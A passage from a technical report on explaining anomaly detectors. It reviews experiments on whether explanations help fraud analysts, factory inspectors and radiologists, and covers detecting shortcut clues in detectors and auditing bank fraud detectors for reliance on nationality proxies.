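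The figure is harder to interpret because all the explanation arms came after the score arm, with the shams last. The analysts approved 81% of payments with the score alone and nearly 86% with the shams, so they may have become more lenient as the experiment went on. Mixing the order of the arms would have separated this effect from the effect of the explanations.

Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Losses were also highest with LIME, though not significantly. The analysts noticed that the sham explanations were poor, since they rated the quality of the information lower than when they had no explanation. Yet they didn't escalate more of those payments or decide them differently. A bank therefore can't learn much about whether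 an explanation improves analysts' work by asking them how useful it is.

In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that didn't make sense, which saved time, while another double-checked them. At least some analysts seem to have checked the listed values more carefully than they would at work, which may explain part of the delay. The analysts also got no feedback on their errors during the experiment, unlike in their job, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful.

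### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

In both experiments, explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain in the first experiment as significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that it was not. The score itself had opposite effects, lowering accuracy from 62% to 51% in the first experiment and raising it from 77% to 82% in the second.

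Part of the difference is arithmetic. If $b$ is the share of frauds, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = b \times \text{recall} + (1-b) \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

In the first experiment, analysts who saw only the data caught 36% of frauds and blocked 16% of honest payments. At those rates, if 15% of payments had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been 77%, almost exactly what the second experiment found. With explanations, analysts caught fewer frauds but also blocked fewer honest payments. At 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been between 78% and 81%, slightly better than with data only. The first experiment's finding that analysts decide best without any model therefore depends on its artificial share of frauds.

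The same calculation gives 72% for the score arm, well below the 82% in the second experiment, so the analysts must have behaved differently there. They may have expected the usual share of frauds. Jesus and colleagues note that the analysts classified 77% of payments as legitimate, although half were fraudulent. But that expectation should have affected the data arm too.

Chance is another likely cause. The score arm of the first experiment had only 200 payments, so the margin of error was about six points either way, and the fall in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.08, with a threshold of 0.10). The analysts also agreed with each other much less often in that arm. On the small set of payments that all three reviewed, two analysts agreed 77% of the time when they saw only the data and 63% when they saw the score. After correction for chance, agreement in the score arm was about zero.

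The second experiment deserves more weight because it included more payments, sham explanations and a realistic share of frauds. But it used the same three people, so it is not an independent confirmation. They were the retailer's entire team of fraud analysts, so a test with more analysts would have needed another company.

Both experiments also used only borderline payments, because the retailer automatically approved 82% of payments and rejected 3%. Explaining an uncertain score helps little, because the explanation lists some features that suggest fraud and others that suggest the opposite. Explanations might help analysts more when they also review an anomaly detector's highest scores, but neither experiment tested this.

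### Heat maps in a factory and a clinic

Explanations gave much better results in a study with photographs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing where the board differed from normal.

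The score came from an anomaly detector in the strict sense. The researchers gave it only pictures of faultless boards, and it measured how similar each new picture was to them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to anomaly detection than the two fraud experiments, which used a model trained on labelled cases.

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had them. Here the score came from a classifier trained on labelled X-rays. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the study's reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of faulty items that people judged correctly and the share of faultless items that they judged correctly.

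| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Faultless boards rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct output followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong output overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% |
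| Healthy X-rays marked as having lesions | 32.2% | 22.8% |
| Correct output followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong output overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heat map raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 12) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (roughly 1 to 8). Neither group took longer with the heat map.

With the heat map, a worker inspecting 200 boards caught about 26 of the 28 defects instead of 23, and wrongly rejected about one faultless board instead of eight. Most of the gain came from workers trusting the detector more. On its own, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, higher than that of workers who saw only its score. These workers each overruled it on about 13 boards where it was right, compared with only three with the heat map.

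The workers with heat maps also corrected more of the detector's mistakes, but this result rests on only the five boards, out of 200, that the detector got wrong. The classifier was wrong about five of the 50 X-rays. Radiologists who saw the heat map overruled 51% of the wrong outputs, compared with 58% for those who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, but the heat map may also have made radiologists rely too much on the classifier. Those who saw the heat map still did better overall because the classifier was usually right.

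The radiologists caught no more lesions with the heat map. They were already cautious, and they caught 90% of lesions, well above the classifier's 71%. The heat map did reduce false alarms, which for real patients would mean fewer unnecessary scans.

Senoner and colleagues did not use sham heat maps, so the study can't separate the effect of the highlighted places from the effect of having a heat map at all. For circuit boards, the highlighted places probably mattered, since a worker who spends five seconds on a picture benefits from knowing where to look. Volunteers recruited online, who had no factory experience, gained 6.3 points in balanced accuracy, nearly as much as the workers. This suggests that the heat map helped mainly by showing people where to look. If the benefit had come from letting experts compare the detector's reasoning with their own knowledge, the volunteers should have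 gained much less.

In this experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, a higher share than the workers usually see. This is less of a problem than the artificial share in the first fraud experiment, because balanced accuracy doesn't change with the share of defects. The workers may still have searched more carefully than usual. The study cites an earlier experiment on medical diagnosis in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Participants in that experiment had also seen deliberately biased models, which may have made them trust the explanations less.

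### Highlights in the wrong place

A heat map that helps people find a fault can also stop them from looking elsewhere. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this with pictures of chocolate moulds, some of which contained faulty bars. Participants always learned whether an AI system had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the supposed fault.

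The researchers simulated the AI system and placed the boxes by hand, so they could control exactly when and how the system was wrong. Sometimes it missed a fault or reported one that didn't exist. In other cases, it correctly reported a fault, but the box marked an intact bar elsewhere in the mould.

The boxes made participants faster. Participants made fewer errors when a box marked the real fault, but more errors than without a box when it marked an intact bar, even though the system had correctly told them that the mould was faulty. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, which may explain the extra errors. The amount of searching varied a lot between participants, so an average can hide a few inspectors who hardly search at all.

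Researchers who study visual cues have known about this effect for decades and call it attentional tunnelling. Müller and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient with cancer had none. Another study found that marks helped less skilled readers and harmed highly skilled ones. The risk also grows as cues become more reliable, because people rely more on a system that is usually right and are less prepared when it is wrong.

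Whether highlights are worth having depends on how often they are in the right place. Let $q$ be the share of faults that the highlight marks correctly, $g$ the gain in detection when it does, and $c$ the loss when it marks something else. Highlights increase the number of faults found only if

$$q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

Suppose inspectors find 85% of faults without highlights, 95% when the highlight is correct and 55% when it is misplaced. Then the gain from a correct highlight, $g$, is 10 points, the loss from a misplaced one, $c$, is 30 points, and highlights help only if more than 75% of them are correct. These numbers are invented, but an organisation can measure its own by including some misplaced highlights in a test on old pictures.

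Even a faithful explanation can put the highlight in the wrong place, as the error map of the contaminated bottle did.

### When explanations help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments on heat maps and similar image highlights. The highlights sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or made it worse. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference. The later journal version (2025) reports that the results depended strongly on how accurate the AI system was.

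The review separates tasks about the image, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a lesion, from tasks about the AI system, such as predicting its output or finding its biases. Highlights helped less often in tasks about the image, and usually only when the system was right. In tasks about the system, they usually helped when the system was wrong. An analyst judging a flagged item is doing the first kind of task, and an auditor looking for clues the detector should not use is doing the second. The evidence therefore supports explanations more strongly for auditing than for deciding individual cases. It covers only images, and Müller did not exclude experiments with weak methods.

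The fraud and factory experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results, and the most important is probably whether people can check the explanation on the spot. A factory worker who sees a bright patch on a circuit board can compare that component with the faultless one, but a fraud analyst who sees that the customer's email address raised the score still doesn't know whether the customer is honest. Müller cites a review by Fok and Weld, who concluded that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI system's output.

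Explanations are also more likely to help when they point to something the person would have missed. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model used the same signals as the analysts, who already had the whole payment on the screen. A small defect among the hundreds of components on a circuit board is easier to overlook. The invented supplier payment is more like the circuit board, because the explanation led the analyst to the changed bank details. A bank testing whether explanations help should include enough cases where the analyst could easily miss what the explanation shows, and report them separately.

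Explanations also improve decisions only if the detector is worth following. The heat map helped workers mainly by making them more likely to accept the output of a detector that was better than they were. The retailer's analysts reviewed payments that the model could not classify with confidence, so they had less to gain from agreeing with it. If a detector is often wrong, an explanation that makes people follow it more will make their decisions worse.

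Unusual items are often harmless, but this is also largely not a problem with circuit boards. Any clear difference from the faultless board is likely to be a defect, so a heat map of differences is nearly a map of defects. The factory results therefore apply best to products that should all look the same.

For payments and similar data, a bank could start by showing analysts the score and letting them open the explanation when they want it. This would limit the delay that the retailer's analysts had on every payment. The bank could also hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The experiments described here didn't compare these arrangements, so the bank would need to test them with its own analysts.

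These experiments all tested bars, heat maps or boxes, not text written by a language model. Text may increase over-reliance because it can state a conclusion along with the reasons, and a wrong conclusion can sound as convincing as a right one. A good test would include a sham arm in which equally fluent text names the wrong features, and enough wrong scores to show whether analysts still overrule them. Asking analysts whether the text is helpful is not enough, because the retailer's analysts were most confident in their decisions when they saw the explanations associated with the highest losses.

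## Finding detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

Staff have little reason to investigate a detector that shows the Clever Hans effect, because its flags are correct. Errors appear only when the wrong clue changes, perhaps because a new camera produces less noise. An auditor can look for this fault in advance by comparing the explanations of many items, including those the detector classified correctly.

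### From one flag to the whole detector

Suppose a sawmill uses an anomaly detector to find damaged boards in photographs. An auditor begins with heat maps for a few hundred flagged boards and as many unflagged ones. Comparing the two groups helps the auditor spot clues that add about the same amount to every board's score, since those clues can't explain why the detector flagged some boards and not others.

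The auditor then groups the heat maps by what they highlight. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) automated this step for image classifiers with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. SpRAy computes a heat map for each picture by layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and links those that resemble each other. A group is a set of maps with many links among themselves and few to the rest. SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue close to zero, so the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4 would suggest four groups.

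One classifier's heat maps for pictures of horses fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted a line of text naming the picture's source, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this text. SpRAy also revealed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds at the edges to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing that the network used the padding.

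*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three programs for this work. Zennit computes the heat maps, CoRelAy groups them, and ViRelAy displays the groups in a web browser. A payments auditor can group feature attributions in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that grouping explanations finds real faults without reporting false ones. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five irrelevant sounds planted in training data. The classifiers learned to rely on four of them. Grouping the explanations clearly identified three, but identified the fourth, wind, only as a vague "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms about classifiers that had not learned a planted clue. However, the test covers classifiers trained on labels, and planted clues may be easier to recognise than accidental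 ones.

Once there are groups, someone who knows the product has to judge whether each clue makes sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. A production engineer would know that speed is the wrong clue, but a programmer might well accept it.

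The last step is to change the suspected clue and score the items again. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence that they showed horses dropped sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its output changed from "car" to "horse". With an anomaly detector, any clumsy edit can make a picture unusual and raise its score, so an auditor also needs to make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture to see how much of the change is due to editing alone.

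### Three detectors and the Clever Hans score

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for wrong clues in anomaly detectors. They used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of distortion, and MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 products and materials with and without defects. They tested a kernel density detector, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector, which measured distances in the feature space of a network trained beforehand on other images. Both datasets come with a record of which pixels are anomalous, so the researchers could compare each heat map with the true location of the anomaly. Their Clever Hans score is the difference between how well a detector finds anomalies and how well its heat maps match them:

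$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Detection accuracy here means the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. The fraction measures the agreement between the heat map and the marked defect, where $h_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, with negative values set to zero, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the defect and 0 outside. Agreement is 100% if the map highlights the whole defect evenly and nothing else, and 0% if the map and the defect don't overlap.

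The highest Clever Hans score in the study was 76.0, for the deep detector on toothbrushes. Its detection accuracy was 96.4%, so the agreement was only 96.4 − 76.0 = 20.4%. The table gives this case and three others, with agreement worked out in the same way:

| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy | Clever Hans score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
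| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Kernel density | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |

An agreement of 20% can mean different things. If a defect covers 4% of the picture, a map that highlights every pixel equally has an agreement of 20%, because the formula gives the square root of 0.04. A map that highlights 4% of the defect's pixels and nothing else also has an agreement of 20%, although the detector would be using the right clue. The Clever Hans score can also be high for a detector that is often wrong. The kernel density detector scored 53.7 on zippers, although its detection accuracy of 61.4% was little better than guessing. The score is therefore useful for choosing which heat maps to inspect, but it can't replace looking at them.

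The maps showed several faults in the detectors. For wood, the kernel density detector's map highlighted the stripes of the grain far more than the small holes that were the real damage. For the contaminated bottle described earlier, the autoencoder's map highlighted the edge. For zippers, most of the deep detector's score came from the border between the fabric and the white background, not from the open part of the zipper. In one set of distorted digits, the inside of each digit had turned from white to black, but the autoencoder's map highlighted only the outline.

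### Why each kind of detector picks up wrong clues

The source tags on the horse pictures were a fault in the data. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the anomaly detectors' faults mainly to how the detectors work, and argue that these faults occur even with vast amounts of data.

A kernel density detector is supposed to compare a new photograph with the past photographs most like it. But in data with many thousands of features, all the distances between items become similar, so no past photograph is much closer than the rest. Kauffmann and colleagues show that the score then reduces approximately to the distance from the average photograph $\bar{x}$:

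$$o(x) \approx \|x - \bar{x}\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The average of many boards is a smooth brown surface, because the grain lies in a different place on each. Suppose the grain makes a board differ from this average by 0.1 in each of 50,000 pixels, and holes add a difference of 1 in each of 200 pixels. If the score is the sum of the squared differences, the grain contributes 500 and the holes contribute 200. With a threshold of 600, the detector passes a sound board at 500 and flags a damaged one at 700. It will do well on a test set in which all boards have similar grain. But a sound board whose grain has 20% more contrast scores 720 and is flagged, while a damaged board whose grain has 20% less contrast scores 520 and passes.

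An autoencoder's score is unreliable when the copy of an unusual item doesn't resemble any real item. The difference between the item and its copy then depends on what the network reproduces badly, which may have nothing to do with the anomaly. The deep one-class detector relies on a network that compresses the picture, which can discard the detail that would reveal a defect.

The argument is strongest for kernel density detectors, because it follows from the mathematics. For the other two, it is plausible and fits the heat maps. Kauffmann and colleagues did not retrain the detectors on more or different data to see whether the faults would go away.

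### Fine noise in product photographs

A later study by Kauffmann and colleagues, a 2024 preprint published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, did change the data. It tested D2Neighbors, the detector mentioned earlier that missed many more defects after the resizing method changed. D2Neighbors scores a photograph by its distance from the most similar photographs of undamaged products. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.9 on five MVTec products: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its heat maps showed that most of each anomaly score came from the actual defect, but part came from the background, where nothing was wrong.

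The highlighted pixels didn't show what was unusual about the background, so the researchers also divided the scores by frequency. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to differences between neighbouring pixels. If $v_k$ are these patterns and $u$ is a past photograph, then

$$\|x-u\|^2 = \sum_k \bigl(v_k \cdot (x-u)\bigr)^2$$

The contributions of the patterns therefore add up to the whole squared distance. For example, if a two-pixel picture differs from a past picture by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The broad pattern depends on the sum of the two differences and contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8. The fine pattern depends on how much they differ from each other and contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. In the product photographs, the background's contribution came mostly from the finest patterns, that is,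 from noise.

This finding led to a testable prediction. D2Neighbors works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink the originals first. The usual method kept single pixels and dropped those in between, which leaves a lot of fine noise in the small picture. The researchers switched to a method that blends neighbouring pixels, as a factory might do in a routine software update. Missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. These averages imply that precision stayed at about 87% or 88%, so nearly all the harm came from missed defects.

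A factory could easily overlook this failure, because the new pictures are better than the old ones. Blending removed noise that had been adding to every picture's score, so all the scores fell and many damaged products no longer reached the threshold. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, points out that less noise in the data can make a detector treat every item as normal.

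The researchers repaired the detector with a filter that slightly blurs each picture before the detector scores it. They also tested PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares small patches of a picture in the feature space of a pretrained network, and versions of D2Neighbors that raise the pixel differences to a power other than 2. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
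|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D2Neighbors, power 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, power 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The blur almost removed the effect of the resizing method, and both detectors also did better on the original pictures. Changing the power helped less. The example of the boards shows why the power matters. If 50,000 pixels differ by 0.1 each and 200 pixels differ by 1 each, the small differences contribute 5,000 and the large ones 200 with a power of 1. With a power of 2, they contribute 500 and 200, and with a power of 4, only 5 and 200.

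A blur can also remove a real defect such as a hairline crack. The researchers used only the five products on which D2Neighbors already did well, so a factory should test the filter on the smallest defects it needs to find.

### Is the detector wrong, or the heat map?

A heat map that misses the defect may misrepresent what the detector relied on. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) compares explanation methods by removing frequency bands from machine recordings and checking whether the anomaly score changes most for the bands each method rated as important. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and scores it again, did best. Grad-CAM, which uses the inner layers of a network to find important regions, did not consistently pick out the right bands. But occlusion had an advantage because it works in much the same way as the test.

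*Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, a review of explanation methods, warns that a detector that captures the anomaly poorly can also make a good explanation method look bad. It gives the detectors in the 2020 study by Kauffmann and colleagues as an example.

The resizing test avoids the problem because it doesn't use a heat map. The explanations suggested that the detector relied on fine noise, and when the researchers removed it, the detector failed as expected. With the blur filter, D2Neighbors still reached an F1 score of 0.93 on the smoother pictures, so the defects remained easy to detect without fine detail. This makes it unlikely that the scores fell only because blending pixels also softens the edges of real defects.

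The examples from 2020 were not tested this way, and some are more certain than others. The bottle example leaves little doubt, because an autoencoder's error map shows the terms that make up the score. The deep detector's map is less direct, because the method passes the score back through many layers. To check the zipper example, an auditor could replace the open part with closed teeth from another photograph. If the score hardly fell, the detector must have been relying on something else.

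### What accuracy on a test set cannot show

Test pictures usually come from the same cameras and period as the training pictures, so a wrong clue works equally well on both. A high score on such a test shows that the detector will probably do well while conditions stay the same, but not which clue it uses or what would make it fail.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) gives an example from network security, using 3.6 million records of traffic between internet-connected devices. Its models were trained on labelled attacks, so they were not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. The dataset's creators had recorded each type of attack on different days. With 55 features of the traffic itself, a model based on decision trees reached an average F1 score of 92.6%. Adding the time of each connection raised the score to 99.3%. The model could learn which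 days had attacks, but that doesn't help it detect future ones. A simple linear model gained nothing from the times, because it can treat later traffic as more or less suspicious but can't pick out particular days.

The same study also shows why an auditor has to test a suspected clue. Apart from one type of attack, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single computer, so its address looked like an easy way to identify attacks. But removing all device addresses only lowered the F1 score from 88.4% to 88.1%. The model may not have needed the addresses, or other features may have carried the same information. Removing port numbers and software details as well raised the score to 92.6%, but results varied by six to eight points between runs, so the gain is uncertain. Without those features, the model also caught none of the attacks in which an infected device sends hidden signals through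 address lookups, down from 28%.

When Roy and Minu split the records at random, records from the same recording session ended up in both the training and the test data, and the share of attacks detected rose by up to 14 percentage points. Putting each session entirely in one set or the other gives a more reliable result, but it would not have exposed the clue in the recording times, because the test sessions came from the same days as the training sessions.

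A model can also do well on average but badly on one group of items. In their later study, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections, using features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and their captions. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It was right about every image from one collection, but in the other it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the images from patients who did not have it. Explanations showed that PubMedCLIP had treated X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them. An anomaly detector that measures distances in the same feature space could have the same fault.

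In *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026) examined a related problem in surveillance video. The detectors were trained on videos labeled for whether something unusual happens, but not when. The standard test compares anomalous frames with normal frames from any video. Suppose one camera's video has 100 anomalous and 100 normal frames, and a detector scores them all 0.8. A second camera's video has 800 normal frames, which all score 0.2. The AUC is 94%, although the detector can't tell when anything happened. If the test compares only frames from the same video, the AUC drops to 50%.

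Abdulaziz and Bondarev also compared scores for normal footage alone, where differences can't be due to an anomaly. They sorted the videos by 12 properties, such as viewpoint and location, and calculated how often a video with a given property scored higher than one without it. Every detector they examined gave systematically different scores to videos with different resolutions or colour encodings. An auditor can also use this check on other kinds of data, because it needs only normal items and no heat maps.

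### Repairs beyond blurring

If each type of detector has its own weakness, combining them may help. In the 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues put the scores of the three detectors on the same scale and averaged them:

$$o_{\text{combined}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(o_{\text{density}}(x) + o_{\text{auto}}(x) + o_{\text{deep}}(x)\bigr)$$

An item then gets a high score if at least one detector rates it very unusual. The combined detector was less accurate than the deep detector alone, which is not surprising, since the deep detector averaged 88% accuracy over the 15 products and the other two only about 63%. But the combined detector's heat maps overlapped the real defects more often, and the researchers ranked it first when they considered accuracy and the Clever Hans score together. They expect it to work better under new conditions but did not test this, so the evidence for the blur filter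 is stronger.

When the fault lies in a pretrained network, developers can remove the parts that respond to the wrong clue. The later study did this with CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures with text and is the basis of PubMedCLIP. A classifier based on CLIP recognised types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. After they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it.

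Choosing a different pretrained network can also help. *Localizing to Debias* (2026) applies Abdulaziz and Bondarev's check to a video detector and measures how far the comparisons between kinds of normal footage depart from an even 0.5. Adding a component that locates the anomaly in the frame reduced the average departure from 0.113 to 0.100. Switching to another pretrained network reduced it by 0.020.

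Changes in lighting or camera position are harder to filter out than fine noise, and they tend to cause false positives rather than missed defects. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports that, under the strongest changes, two detectors scored most normal pictures higher than they had scored a typical anomaly under the original conditions. *NFAD* (2026) proposes a repair that doesn't require retraining. It finds the directions in which a picture's features move when the conditions change but the content doesn't, and removes them from the feature space before scoring. This made detectors more robust to artificial disturbances, including some it was not designed for.

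Such a repair can remove evidence of real damage if a defect changes the features the same way a shadow does. *ShiftSplit-AD* (2026), which tried to separate the two kinds of change in each picture, found a trade-off between suppressing the effects of new conditions and keeping information about defects. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection* suggests a simpler precaution outside the detector, which is to monitor the lighting and the camera's position and set a separate threshold for each condition.

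Papers on repairs also use "shortcut" for another fault, described earlier, in which reconstruction-based detectors copy defects too well. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) prevents this by adding noise to the compressed code and filtering frequencies inside the network. A detector with this fault misses the defects, so an auditor who inspects only correct flags would not find the fault.

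## Testing for reliance on nationality and its proxies

A detector that relies on image noise may fail when a factory updates its software, but one that relies on nationality can keep working as before while honest people from small groups face more checks than everyone else. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this because they give high scores to whatever is rare.

### Why small groups get higher scores

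Suppose the bank adds nationality to its density-based detector, and group A makes up 98% of its customers and group B 2%. Nationality then adds −ln(0.98) = 0.02 points to each payment by a member of group A and −ln(0.02) = 3.9 points to each payment by a member of group B. With a threshold of 12, the detector flags a group A payment if its other features add at least 11.98 points, but a group B payment if they add at least 8.1. The other features of a group B payment can therefore be 49 times as probable as those of a group A payment and still lead to a flag.

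Other types of detector can have the same problem even when the data doesn't record nationality. An autoencoder, for example, trains mostly on the larger group, so it may reproduce the smaller group's behaviour less accurately. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) simulated two groups and gradually reduced the size of one. As that group shrank, its scores rose and the detector flagged its members more often compared with those of the larger group.

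### What an explanation reveals and what a proxy hides

When nationality is an input, a feature attribution lists it with its 3.9 points, and anyone who reads the explanation can object. The bank might respond by deleting the nationality column. But suppose that 80% of group B and 5% of group A hold a foreign bank account, and that the new detector flags 10% of account holders and 2% of other customers. Its flag rates are then

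$$\text{Group B: } 0.80 \times 10\% + 0.20 \times 2\% = 8.4\%$$

$$\text{Group A: } 0.05 \times 10\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.4\%$$

The detector still flags group B 3.5 times as often as group A, but its explanations mention only the foreign account. These explanations are faithful, because the detector treats people with a foreign account the same way in both groups. The difference in flag rates is between groups, so it can't appear in the explanation of a single flag.

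Analysts are unlikely to notice it in their queue either. Among 100,000 customers, the detector would flag 2,352 from group A and 168 from group B. Only one flag in 15 would concern group B, so group B wouldn't appear to be under special scrutiny.

Deleting nationality may even make things worse. In this example, 6.5% of all customers have a foreign account, so having one adds 2.7 points. A foreign phone number and a foreign-language setting in the bank's app might follow the same pattern. If the detector treats the three features as independent, a customer with all of them gets 8.2 extra points, more than twice what nationality added. Shekhar and colleagues make the general point that proxies give members of a minority more ways to stand out.

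Unequal flagging can also distort later models. Suppose 1% of each group commits fraud and the flags are no better than chance. Among 10,000 customers from each group, the bank would find about eight frauds by investigating 840 people in group B and about two by investigating 240 in group A. If it then trained a risk-scoring model on these results and counted everyone else as honest, the model would learn that fraud is 3.5 times as common in group B.

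### Five tests

An auditor can start with the easiest test, listing every input, including those the bank calculates from other data. Country of birth and language are easy to recognise as proxies. A postcode, the first digits of a phone number or a missing credit history are easier to overlook, and a photograph of a face can also reveal origin. The list shows which features to investigate, but not how much the detector relies on them.

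The auditor then averages the explanations over many customers, separately for each group. The foreign account contributes an average of 2.2 points for group B and 0.2 for group A, a difference of two points. Over all customers, the average is only 0.24 points because few people have a foreign account, so it would rank near the bottom of a general summary.

Next, the auditor trains a separate model to predict nationality from the detector's other inputs. Accuracy is a poor measure, since a model that always predicts "group A" is right 98% of the time. The AUC is better, because it stays at 50% if the inputs contain no information about the group. The foreign account feature alone gives an AUC of 87.5%. Leaving out one feature at a time shows which features carry information that the others don't.

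A quicker method is to measure how strongly each feature is associated with the protected attribute. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using loan data in which the applicant's university was a proxy for gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association with gender was at least 0.42 for university and at most 0.08 for any other categorical feature. This method can miss features that reveal a group only in combination, whereas a trained model can find such combinations. Neither method shows whether the detector uses the information.

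The fourth test compares results between groups. Suppose that 1% of each group commits fraud and that the detector flags every fraud. Among 10,000 customers from each group, the results would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged customers | 240 | 840 |
| Frauds flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Honest customers flagged | 140 | 740 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 7.5% |
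| Precision | 42% | 12% |

Recall is equal, so the detector meets the fairness standard called equality of opportunity. Yet an honest member of group B is five times as likely to be flagged. An auditor can make the detector look fair by reporting only recall, or unfair by reporting only how often honest people are flagged.

The result also depends on which outcome is compared. Goyal and colleagues describe a rule in US anti-discrimination law under which a group's acceptance rate should be at least four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. If "not flagged" counts as acceptance, the rates here are 91.6% and 97.6%, a ratio of 0.94. This is well above the 0.8 threshold, although group B is flagged at 3.5 times the rate of the other group.

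Recall is harder to compare across groups than flag rates, because the bank finds out whether customers committed fraud mainly by investigating them. To estimate how many frauds the detector misses in each group, the bank must also investigate a random sample of unflagged customers. Results for small groups are also uncertain. With 200 customers from group B, a flag rate of 8.4% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points.

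Finally, the auditor changes the suspected feature and scores the same customers again. If nationality is not an input, changing it has no effect, so the auditor must change the proxy. If foreign accounts alone caused the difference, changing them all to domestic ones would lower group B's flag rate from 8.4% to 2%. If the rate fell only to 5%, the rest of the difference would have to come from other features that account holders share.

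As with edited photographs, the edit itself can raise the score, for instance if the new record has a foreign nationality but otherwise matches the habits of group A. The auditor should therefore make the change in both directions. If the score rises both times, the mismatch is probably the cause.

### Holding the data that the tests require

The auditor needs to know each customer's group to split results by group or train a model to predict nationality. A bank usually records nationality when it checks a customer's identity, but it rarely knows a customer's ethnic origin. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data on ethnic origin except for listed purposes, but it does not list nationality as specially protected. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data won't do and strict safeguards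 are in place.

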